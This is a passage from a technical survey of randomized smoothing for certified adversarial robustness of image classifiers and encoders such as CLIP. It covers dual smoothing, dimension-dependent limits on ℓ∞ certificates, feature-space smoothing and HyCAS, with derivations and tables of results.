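The failure appears in a one-pixel example where the base classifier returns B for inputs between −0.6 and 0.6 and A for all others, and the system chooses between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.

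| Input | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 1 | System returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B, radius 0.30 | A, radius 0.17 | B, radius 0.30 |
| 0.5 | B, radius 0.10 | A, radius 0.24 | A, radius 0.24 |

The system certifies that every input within 0.30 of the first input gets the same label, but the second input is only 0.2 away and gets a different one. Each radius is correct for a fixed σ, because the proof compares two Gaussians of the same width. Here, the attacker's change to the input also changes σ, so the two widths differ.

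*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives its own counterexample and describes an early fix, in which the system stores every input it has certified and gives the same label to any later input that falls inside a certified ball. The labels then depend on the order in which the inputs arrive.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) certifies predictions when σ varies between inputs, without needing a memory. Suppose the chosen σ is the same for every input within a distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary certificate at that σ has radius R_c. Then the prediction cannot change within the smaller of the two distances, because the system behaves there exactly like one with a fixed noise level.

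To obtain R_σ, they treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth that too:

1. A network called the variance estimator looks at many noisy copies of the image, all with σ = 1, and votes for 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The usual certificate for this vote is R_σ.
2. The classifier labels fresh noisy copies at the winning noise level, which gives R_c.
3. The system reports the smaller radius. Each stage may fail with probability α/2, so the total risk is still at most α.

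If 95% of the estimator's votes go to σ = 0.5 and the classifier then returns "panda" for 90% of its copies, R_σ is about 1.64 and the classifier's radius is about 0.64. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.64. If only 60% of the votes agree on σ, R_σ and the certified radius both fall to 0.25. Splitting α reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 at σ = 1 when the classifier gives 99% of 100,000 copies the same label.

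To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certified the training images at every noise level, using 100 noisy copies of each image. The estimator's targets give more weight to noise levels with larger radii, so training penalises a choice with a slightly smaller radius less than one that yields no certificate. They then fine-tuned the classifier at the noise levels the estimator selected. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

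The next two tables give certified accuracy (%) with 10,000 copies per image. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level σ that can certify each image. The fixed-σ rows are for diffusion denoised smoothing without fine-tuning.

| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
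| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 4.89 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.34 | 41.28 | 29.01 | 12.73 | 3.54 |
| Multiscale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 5.31 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 6.65 |

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
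| Dual, same classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The paper's headline results are relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6% (6.1 percentage points) at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% (7.0 points) at a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet. But on both datasets, plain smoothing with a fixed noise level of σ = 0.5, without fine-tuning, beats the fine-tuned dual system at every radius in the tables where plain smoothing certifies any images. The dual system's advantage is at a radius of 2.0, where it still certifies some images and plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies none.

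A perfect choice of σ would match or beat every fixed level at every radius, so the loss must come from the estimator. Either it picks a poor noise level or its own radius is the smaller of the two. A better estimator could therefore bring much larger gains. The theorem is sound, and Sun and colleagues have formalised its proof in the proof checker Lean. It also allows a different classifier for each noise level, so a system can send each image to a classifier specialised for the level chosen.

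### Certified scores in 2025 and 2026

The last table follows the advice to report the best result at each radius. The 2019–2022 column gives the highest figure from any method of those years, at any σ. "Easy images" is the training method from the 2025 conference paper criticising the average certified radius, also at its best σ. The dual system has to cover all radii with one model.

| Dataset and radius | Best of 2019–2022 | Easy images | Dual, fine-tuned |
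|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 79.3 | 69.1 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 52.4 | 48.3 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 19 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54.3 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 17.0 |

Among the older methods, diffusion denoised smoothing has the best results at the two smallest radii on each dataset, and ensembles of base classifiers have the best results at most of the others. Neither newer method beats them except on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, where the easy-image method leads by a point or two without a pretrained classifier. The strongest claim from this period comes from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who report that their training on adversarial noise, which starts from diffusion denoised smoothing, improves on it.

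Small differences between papers' ImageNet scores mean little, because researchers often certify only 500 images, and with so few, chance can easily shift a score by two points. Carlini and colleagues reported 67.8% for diffusion denoised smoothing at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, while the dual-smoothing paper measured 64.4% for the same method and settings.

Smoothing's lead over Lipschitz networks is much larger than that. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, diffusion denoised smoothing certifies 54.3% of images, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt, though it needs far more computation per image.

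## Other norms and the effect of dimension

Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the certificate it gives depends only on the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The same voting procedure can certify other kinds of perturbation if the noise comes from a different distribution.

The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the ℓ0 "norm" counts the values that change. For the perturbation (3, −4, 0), the ℓ1 norm is 7 and the ℓ0 norm is 2. Laplace or uniform noise suits defences against ℓ1 attacks, and random masking suits defences against attacks that change a few pixels.

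Levine and Feizi proposed the masking method, in which the classifier receives only a few randomly chosen pixels of each copy. Suppose it receives 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and an attacker changes ten. About 60.5% of the masks hide all ten, and on those copies the label cannot change. Class A can therefore lose at most 39.5 percentage points of the vote. If it started with 90%, it keeps at least 50.5% and still wins. If the attacker changes eleven pixels, class A could lose 42.5 points and fall below half, so the certificate covers ten pixels.

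### A certificate for uniform noise

Deriving the certificate for uniform noise takes little more than calculating the volume of a box. The noise adds an independent random number, drawn uniformly between −b and b, to each pixel value. The noisy copies of x are therefore spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 2b, centred on x. A perturbation δ shifts this cube by δ. The base classifier gives a point in both cubes the same label whichever input it came from, so only the parts that do not overlap can change the vote.

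1. Along pixel value i, the two cubes overlap for a share 1 − |δᵢ|/(2b) of their width.
2. The overlapping share of the volume is the product of these shares over all pixel values.
3. That product is at least 1 − ‖δ‖₁/(2b). With two shares of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the product is 0.72, and the bound is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.70.
4. Class A therefore loses at most ‖δ‖₁/(2b) of the vote.

A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₁ is less than

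R = 2b · (p_A − 1/2)

With b = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.8.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result. If the noise on each pixel value is independent and symmetric, and the logarithm of its density is concave, the ℓ1 radius is F⁻¹(p_A), where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise on a single pixel value. This radius is tight because, in the worst case, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on one pixel value. The formula covers uniform noise, Gaussian noise and Laplace noise (whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero). The table gives the ℓ1 radii when all three have a standard deviation of 0.577, which is that of uniform noise with b = 1.

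| p_A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Laplace | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.60 | 2.54 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, but its radius can never exceed b. That limit matters less than it seems, since an engineer who needs a larger radius can choose a larger b. When Yang and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius, uniform noise certified far more images than Laplace noise:

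| Certified accuracy (%) at ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 18 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 25 |

They also explained why a cube is the best shape for ℓ1 attacks. When a solid shape shifts slightly, the volume that moves outside its original position is proportional to the area of its shadow along the direction of movement. The worst ℓ1 perturbations run along the pixel axes, and a cube casts its smallest shadows in those directions. For ℓ2 attacks, every direction is equally dangerous, so the best shape is a ball. For ℓ∞ attacks, the best shape is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from. In high dimensions a ball comes close to it, which again favours Gaussian noise.

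### Converting an ℓ∞ budget to ℓ2

To certify an ℓ∞ budget of ε with Gaussian noise, the tester needs an ℓ2 ball large enough to contain every allowed perturbation. The longest ones change all d pixel values by ε and have an ℓ2 length of ε·√d.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Pixel values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
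| ℓ2 radius needed | 1.74 | 6.09 |

A radius of 1.74 can be certified on CIFAR-10 for only a minority of images. Sun and colleagues, who trained on easy images, certified 29.0% of images at a radius of 1.5 and 20.6% at 2.0. Methods that work with the ℓ∞ norm directly, such as interval bound propagation and SortNet, certify 35% to 42% at 8/255.

On ImageNet, the required ℓ2 radius of 6.09 is about twice the largest radius in the usual tables, 3.0. The best method of 2019–2022 certified 23.4% of images at a radius of 3.0, which translates to an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2/255. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, certifying a radius of 6.09 would require a noise level of at least 1.6, even if every copy received the same label.

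Smoothing does better when the budget is small. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the radius needed is 0.43. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports that smoothing certified 62.6% of images at this budget, with 78.8% clean accuracy. The best method without smoothing in the paper's comparison certified 54.0%.

### Why a different noise does not help

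In 2020, three groups independently showed that for ℓ∞ no noise can do much better than Gaussian noise with the conversion. The conversion looks wasteful because the ℓ2 ball also contains perturbations that the ℓ∞ attacker may not use, such as a large change to one pixel. Cohen and colleagues had earlier suggested that other noise distributions might give natural guarantees for other norms.

Their results cover all ℓp norms with p above 2. The ℓp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. It approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. A Gaussian certificate with ℓ2 radius R gives an ℓp radius of

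R / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is R/√d for ℓ∞. The 2020 results show that the certifiable radius must shrink at this rate.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, gave the shortest proof. They assumed that the noise is independent for each pixel value, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ, and that the certificate uses only p_A and p_B. For two classes and the ℓ∞ norm, the argument constructs a base classifier that is easy to attack:

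1. Let the base classifier add up the noise on all the pixel values. It returns A if the sum is below a threshold s and B otherwise, with s chosen so that A has probability p_A.
2. The noise partly cancels in the sum, whose standard deviation is only σ·√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sum exceeds s with probability at most dσ²/(2s²). This probability must equal 1 − p_A, so s is at most σ·√( d / (2(1 − p_A)) ).
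3. An attacker who raises every pixel value by ε moves the sum by d·ε, with no cancellation. The vote is tied when d·ε = s.
4. No certificate based on p_A alone can therefore exceed

ε = s/d ≤ σ / √( 2d(1 − p_A) )

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the limit on the ℓ∞ radius is 5.1/255 on CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise already certifies 2.9/255. On ImageNet, the limit is 0.7/255 and the Gaussian radius is 0.4/255. Uniform noise is the best choice for ℓ1 but much worse for ℓ∞, where its radius is always below 2b/d, or 0.17/255 on CIFAR-10 with b = 1.

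The proof leaves open only the possibility that the base classifier is more reliable under some other noise, which would raise p_A. Kumar and colleagues trained separate CIFAR-10 classifiers on several noise shapes and found that p_A depended almost entirely on the noise's standard deviation rather than its shape.

Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independent noise. They considered any single noise distribution that certifies an ℓp radius of ε for every base classifier whose top class leads by more than a set gap. For at least 99% of the pixel values, the standard deviation of such noise must grow in proportion to ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). ImageNet's d is 49 times that of CIFAR-10, so for ℓ∞ the noise on these pixel values must be seven times as strong. They proved this by finding at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which an ℓ∞ attacker can move a long way, and showing that the noise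 must be widely spread along all of them.

Yang and colleagues tied the limit on the radius directly to accuracy, since showing that the noise must be strong does not by itself prove that accuracy must suffer. They also allowed the noise distribution to vary from image to image. Their mild accuracy condition requires that, for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier still gives noticeably different votes after smoothing. For p above 2, any scheme that meets this condition has a certifiable ℓp radius of at most a constant times d^(−(1/2 − 1/p)). For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the limit is a constant, so the radius cannot keep growing with dimension but need not shrink.

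*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), whose method differs from Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing, also describes the ℓ2 radius as shrinking as dimension grows. It cites a bound by Wu and colleagues of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, however, that ball has a radius of about σ·√d, so the bound is roughly 5σ in any dimension.

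### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

These limits would not matter if σ could grow with √d. Cohen and colleagues argued that it can, because a larger image repeats the same information in more pixels. If an image doubles in width and height, averaging each block of four pixels recovers the original image and halves the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice the σ. Since √d has also doubled, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

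The argument assumes that the extra pixels are redundant, and it holds when they are. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, in proportion to √d. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. Kumar and colleagues shrank the images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 and kept σ at 0.12. In their tests, the larger images had larger certified radii even for ℓp norms with p > 2, because the classifier recognised them much better under noise.

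Kumar and colleagues then compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The typical ℓ2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the ℓ∞ radius was smaller by nearly the full factor of seven. People use larger images for tasks that need the extra detail, such as telling a thousand classes apart, and heavy noise destroys that detail.

### Measuring the vote under a second noise distribution

The impossibility results apply to certificates based only on how often the base classifier returns each class under one noise distribution. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates both p_A and how often the classifier returns A under a second distribution, for instance the same noise restricted to a ball around the image.

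The extra measurement can rule out the worst case behind the usual certificate. If p_A is 0.6, that worst case is a half-space whose boundary lies only 0.25σ from the image. About 40% of the noisy copies in the smaller ball would also fall on the wrong side of that boundary. If the tester finds almost no errors there, the decision region cannot be that half-space, and a larger radius may be safe. Computing the larger radius means solving an optimisation problem with two constraints, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma handles only one.

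Li and colleagues proved that the ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02·σ·√d in sufficiently high dimensions. This gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ regardless of image size, which avoids the limit. If ImageNet's dimension is high enough for the theorem to apply, σ = 1 would give an ℓ2 radius of at least 7.8, more than the 6.09 needed for 4/255.

The theorem requires the noise to follow a modified Gaussian distribution that places more noisy copies close to the image. It also requires the base classifier to make no errors on the shorter noise vectors, such as the shortest half under ordinary Gaussian noise. The second condition is an assumption about both the classifier and the image, and Li and colleagues found evidence that it may hold for a substantial share of ImageNet images.

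But no finite sample can establish that the error rate is exactly zero. In simulations that allowed for sampling error, the growth with dimension soon faded. The gains on real images were modest. With consistency training and 100,000 copies in total, double sampling raised certified accuracy from 16.4% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.75, and from 8.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 3.0. Standard Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods did equally well or slightly better. Li and colleagues suspect that training designed for their certificate would help, since existing methods aim only for a high p_A.

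### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Another way around the limit, suggested by Blum and colleagues, is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) adds noise only within a low-dimensional subspace. Principal component analysis, for example, can find such a subspace by picking the directions in which the training images vary most. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the image into a low-dimensional space, adds Gaussian noise there, then reconstructs an image and classifies it.

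The Gaussian theorem then applies in the smaller space. If the projection is Uᵀx, where the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, the prediction is safe whenever

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ < R

Perturbations in the directions that the projection removes can be of any size, because the classifier never sees them.

Shrinking the image, for example, can help against ℓ∞ attacks. If a system averages 7 × 7 blocks to reduce a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 before adding noise, the largest change to any pixel value cannot increase, so a budget of 4/255 on the original is at most 4/255 on the small image. The ℓ2 radius needed to cover this budget falls from 6.09 to 0.87. But the classifier then has to recognise a thousand classes from 32 × 32 images. The method therefore relies on the data having few relevant dimensions. If the classes differ in fine detail, the projection removes the information the classifier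 needs.

Blum and colleagues also mentioned autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. Khilji and colleagues point out in their September 2026 paper on feasible sets that the certificate needs an extra step when an autoencoder is used. A projection with perpendicular unit columns never lengthens a perturbation, but a learned compression may, so the tester must also prove a bound on how far a perturbation can move the compressed image.

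Their own results concern systems that keep only the noisy copies that fall in a set of acceptable inputs. The ordinary formula can fail when this set is not convex. For such sets, they proved a certificate based on Rényi divergence. The certificate requires a bound on how widely the kept copies spread around every nearby input. Their theorems make no assumption about the distribution of images, but the rule for keeping copies must stay fixed as the input changes.

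In a test of a non-convex filter on 2,000 new images in the style of CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.25, the Rényi certificate covered 381 correctly classified images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Counting discarded copies in the usual formula covered none, and ordinary smoothing without a filter covered 529. The convex case does not avoid the dimension limit, because its radius formula is unchanged and converting the radius to ℓ∞ still means dividing by √d.

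## Adding noise to hidden layers and smoothing features

Randomised smoothing usually adds noise to the image. Some defences add it to the hidden layers instead, or average the features of many noisy copies of the image. An attacker's perturbation may grow in the layers before the noise, so adding noise to hidden layers guarantees robustness only if that growth is limited.

### Random self-ensembles

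Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, placed a noise layer before every convolution. Each noise layer adds fresh Gaussian noise to its input, both in training and at test time. To classify an image, the system runs the network about ten times and averages the class probabilities. This makes one set of weights act as an ensemble of many slightly different networks, with no extra memory.

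The network has to train with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at test time, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 20% even without an attack. With noise during both training and testing, a VGG network kept 86.1% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for a small successful perturbation. At the same attack strength, the best earlier defence kept 48% accuracy and the undefended network kept less than 10%.

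Liu and colleagues argue that training with noise is equivalent to penalising the Lipschitz constant, but their approximation does not show that noise lowers this constant. For small noise, they approximate the average loss by the noise-free loss plus σ²/2 times the sum of its second derivatives. Second derivatives measure curvature, so the extra term would not penalise a loss that rises in a straight line, however steep it is.

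They also say the noise serves to "perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks". This is gradient masking, which a better attack can get around.

Parametric noise injection, which He, Rakin and Fan proposed in 2019, learns how much noise each layer should add. It combines this with adversarial training, probably because training on clean images alone would tend to reduce the noise, since noise makes classification harder. According to *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, the method improved both clean and robust accuracy, but adaptive attacks that average over the noise have often defeated uncertified random defences.

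### Why attackers average the gradient

A noisy network's prediction is an average over many noise draws, so an attacker needs the gradient of that average. One backward pass gives the gradient for a single draw, which can have the wrong sign for many pixels.

Only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters in an ℓ∞ attack, so averaging noisy gradients makes the attack's steps more accurate. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is 1, and the noise makes individual gradients vary with a standard deviation of 5. If they follow a normal distribution, a single gradient has the correct sign 58% of the time, an average of 20 has it 81% of the time, and an average of 100 has it 98% of the time.

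This technique is called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein used it when they ran AutoAttack on random defences, computing 20 gradients at the same point for every step. They also modified Square Attack to keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the network. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that new noise can undo its result.

One of the models they tested was En₅RN, an adversarially trained ensemble by Wang and colleagues (2019) that averages five residual networks with Gaussian noise in every residual block. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 51.48%. The two gradient attacks lowered this to 48.81% and 49.37%, and the full set of attacks lowered it to 45.56%.

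That drop of 5.9 points is moderate compared with those of many other defences. The result is 1.5 points above the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which has no noise, but the architectures differ, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the noise helped. Defences that randomise or repair the input did much worse in the same tests, with one falling from 52.8% to 26.3% and another from 47.6% to 9.9%.

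### When hidden noise carries a proof

The smoothing theorem also applies in feature space. Treat everything after the noise as a base classifier whose input is the hidden representation. The theorem then gives a radius R within which the features can move without changing the majority vote. If the layers before the noise have a Lipschitz constant of L, a perturbation δ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the image is safe within a radius of

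R / L

For two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the features can move by 0.64. With L = 4, the certified radius for the image is 0.16.

Lecuyer and colleagues' system, PixelDP, works on this principle, although its privacy argument gives a looser value of R. They call L the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. PixelDP can add the noise to the image itself, where L is 1, or after an early layer, where L is still easy to bound. Layers after the noise need no constraint. Placing the noise deeper means bounding more layers, which soon makes the radius tiny. As with the margin certificate, a network cannot gain robustness just by enlarging its features, because L grows with them.

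A random self-ensemble could also be certified, because its first noise layer acts directly on the image. The smoothing theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so the later noise layers do not invalidate the certificate. They can strengthen it only by making the predictions more consistent. A useful certificate would need thousands of runs per image instead of ten.

### Smoothing features instead of votes

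In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify the features themselves. Their method protects an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a feature vector, so one guarantee can serve several tasks. They tested encoders including CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

The noise goes on the image, as in ordinary smoothing. Let f(x) be the encoder's features, rescaled to length 1. The smoothed encoder averages them over noisy copies:

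f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The Gaussian robustness score S measures how well the features survive the noise:

S = ½ · ( 1 + E[ cos( f(x + η), f(x) ) ] )

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, so S lies between 0 and 1. The proof treats S like a class probability:

1. Hold the clean features f(x) fixed. For any image t, the quantity ½ · (1 + cos(f(t), f(x))) lies between 0 and 1. Its average over noisy copies of x is S.
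2. Salman and colleagues' Lipschitz bound covers the Gaussian average of any such quantity. After a perturbation δ, the average is therefore at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).
3. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a lower bound on the inner product of f̂(x + δ) and f(x).
4. An average of unit vectors has length at most 1. Dividing by that length turns the inner product into a cosine, and can only increase it if it is positive.

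The result is

cos( f̂(x + δ), f(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) − 1

whenever the right-hand side is positive. Xia and colleagues count an image as protected if the cosine stays at 0.5 or more, which allows the features to turn by up to 60°. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.75, so the certified radius is

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) )

If σ = 0.5 and S = 0.95 (an average cosine of 0.9 under noise), then R = 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.674) = 0.49. A perturbation of length 0.25 leaves the cosine at 0.75 or above.

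The tester has to estimate S, and Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image. They describe no confidence bound for this estimate, although they use one for the vote in ordinary smoothing. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound on averages, would lower an estimate of 0.95 to 0.93 at a failure probability of 0.1%, reducing the radius from 0.49 to 0.41. A sharper bound might reduce the radius less, but without any bound the published radii are estimates rather than strict certificates.

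### The denoiser and the feature mapper

Encoders trained without heavy noise have low S scores. Xia and colleagues raise S by adding two networks, without changing the encoder's weights.

The denoiser, which has about 10 million parameters, cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the encoder. It is trained to restore the original pixels and to keep the features close to those of the clean image. The mapper comes after the encoder and computes a correction to the features, using the noise level as an extra input. Its main loss term encourages high cosine similarity between the corrected and clean features. Two further terms keep the features' averages and spreads realistic and push the correction towards zero when there is no noise.

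The proof assumes nothing else about how the noisy image becomes a feature vector, so it still applies if the system rescales the corrected features to length 1.

Xia and colleagues trained both networks on 5,000 ImageNet images from 50 classes and certified 2,500 other images from the same classes. The table gives the percentage of images whose cosine provably stays above 0.5, with σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 budget | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
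|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 35.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with both networks | 99.5 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 37.2 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 with both networks | 99.7 | 98.1 | 85.6 | 56.4 | 19.4 | 2.3 |

The added networks make most of the difference. For CLIP, they raise the average radius from 0.101 to 0.455.

The attacks were designed to lower the cosine directly, with full access to the encoder and both added networks. This table gives the percentage of images for which the cosine stayed above 0.5.

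| ℓ2 budget | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, PGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 79.8 | 34.2 |
| CLIP, APGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 58.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP 2, APGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 45.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

At a budget of 0.5, the method certifies 37.2% of the CLIP images, but the attacks failed on every image. The proof covers almost no images at 0.75, while APGD needed a budget of about 4 to succeed on a large share. Weak attacks may explain part of this gap, since at a budget of 8 PGD left 79.8% of images protected and APGD left 5.4%. Xia and colleagues do not say whether either attack averaged its gradients over the noise.

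The number of attacked images is also uncertain. The stated total of 90,000 adversarial images implies 2,500 for each combination of encoder, attack and budget. But every reported percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per combination, because that pattern would be an unlikely coincidence with 2,500.

### From stable features to stable labels

Stable features guarantee a stable label if the classifier picks the class whose prototype has the highest cosine with the features. For the winning class y and a rival k, let a_y and a_k be the cosines between the clean features and the two prototypes, and ρ the cosine between the prototypes. The points where the two classes tie have a cosine of at most

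γ = √( 1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

with the clean features. The label is therefore safe while the cosine stays above the largest γ over all rivals. In the radius formula, (1 + γ)/2 replaces 0.75. With a_y = 0.9, a_k = 0.1 and ρ = 0, γ is 0.82, and for S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.49 to 0.15.

On the same 50 ImageNet classes, this method certified about as many images as ordinary smoothing with the same encoder. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 72.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% at a radius of 1, compared with 73.3% and 53.0% for ordinary smoothing. Smoothing features has the advantage that other tasks can reuse the guarantee, but the guarantee can be weak when the choices are similar. When CLIP had to pick the right caption for a photograph, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 45.2% at a radius of 0 and 10.8% at a radius of 0.25.

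The classification radii are larger than the feature radii. Xia and colleagues explain this by saying that a label can stay the same under a bigger shift than the cosine limit of 0.5 allows, but this can be true for at most two of the 50 classes. It requires a γ below 0.5, which is possible only if the clean features point within 30° of the direction from every rival's prototype to the winner's. The angle at the winner in any triangle of prototypes must then be below 60°. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°, so they can't all be below 60°, and no three classes can all meet the condition.

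The larger radii must therefore come from higher scores S, presumably because the small classifier trained on top of the encoder removes much of the variation that the noise causes. The missing confidence bound also matters more when scores are high. For all but those two classes, a radius of 1 at σ = 0.5 requires S to be at least 0.996. At that score, the Hoeffding correction would reduce the radius from 1 to 0.67.

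The attack results for classification are weak evidence of robustness. Accuracy with CLIP stayed at about 86% as the APGD budget rose from 0.5 to 16, even though the attack turned almost all the features by more than 60° at the largest budget. The attack lowered the features' cosine similarity to the clean features, which does not necessarily move them towards another class. Pang and colleagues' attack on their own feature loss had the same fault. An attack on the difference between class scores would be a better test.

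Xia and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They smoothed only its image encoder, using eight noisy copies, so the language model runs once per answer. Eight copies raised the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. On 500 ImageNet pictures from ten classes, accuracy under FOA, the strongest of three attacks, was 87.2% with smoothing and 3.8% without it at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. At 32/255, accuracy with smoothing fell to 35.2%. These results are purely empirical, because a perturbation of 16/255 on a 224 × 224 image can have an ℓ2 length of 24, far beyond any radius the method certifies.

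### HyCAS

Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity (HyCAS), the method introduced in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combines hidden noise with Lipschitz-bounded layers. It replaces each convolution in a standard network with three parallel streams:

- The first uses an ordinary convolution with its spectral norm held to at most 1.
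- The second uses convolution filters with random weights, also normalised, which the system draws afresh.
- The third removes high-frequency detail, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix and then applies a normalised convolution.

Each stream adds attention noise by drawing a random mask m with entries between 0 and 1 and replacing the features h with h + m·h, where the multiplication is entry by entry. This scales each feature by a factor between 1 and 2. A weighted average with separate weights for each channel combines the three streams.

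HyCAS offers two certificates. One is based on the usual majority vote over noisy images, which remains valid with internal noise. The other averages the class scores over the internal noise and uses the margin Δ between the two highest averages. Its certified radius is Δ/4, assuming that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.

### Do stacked blocks stay 2-Lipschitz?

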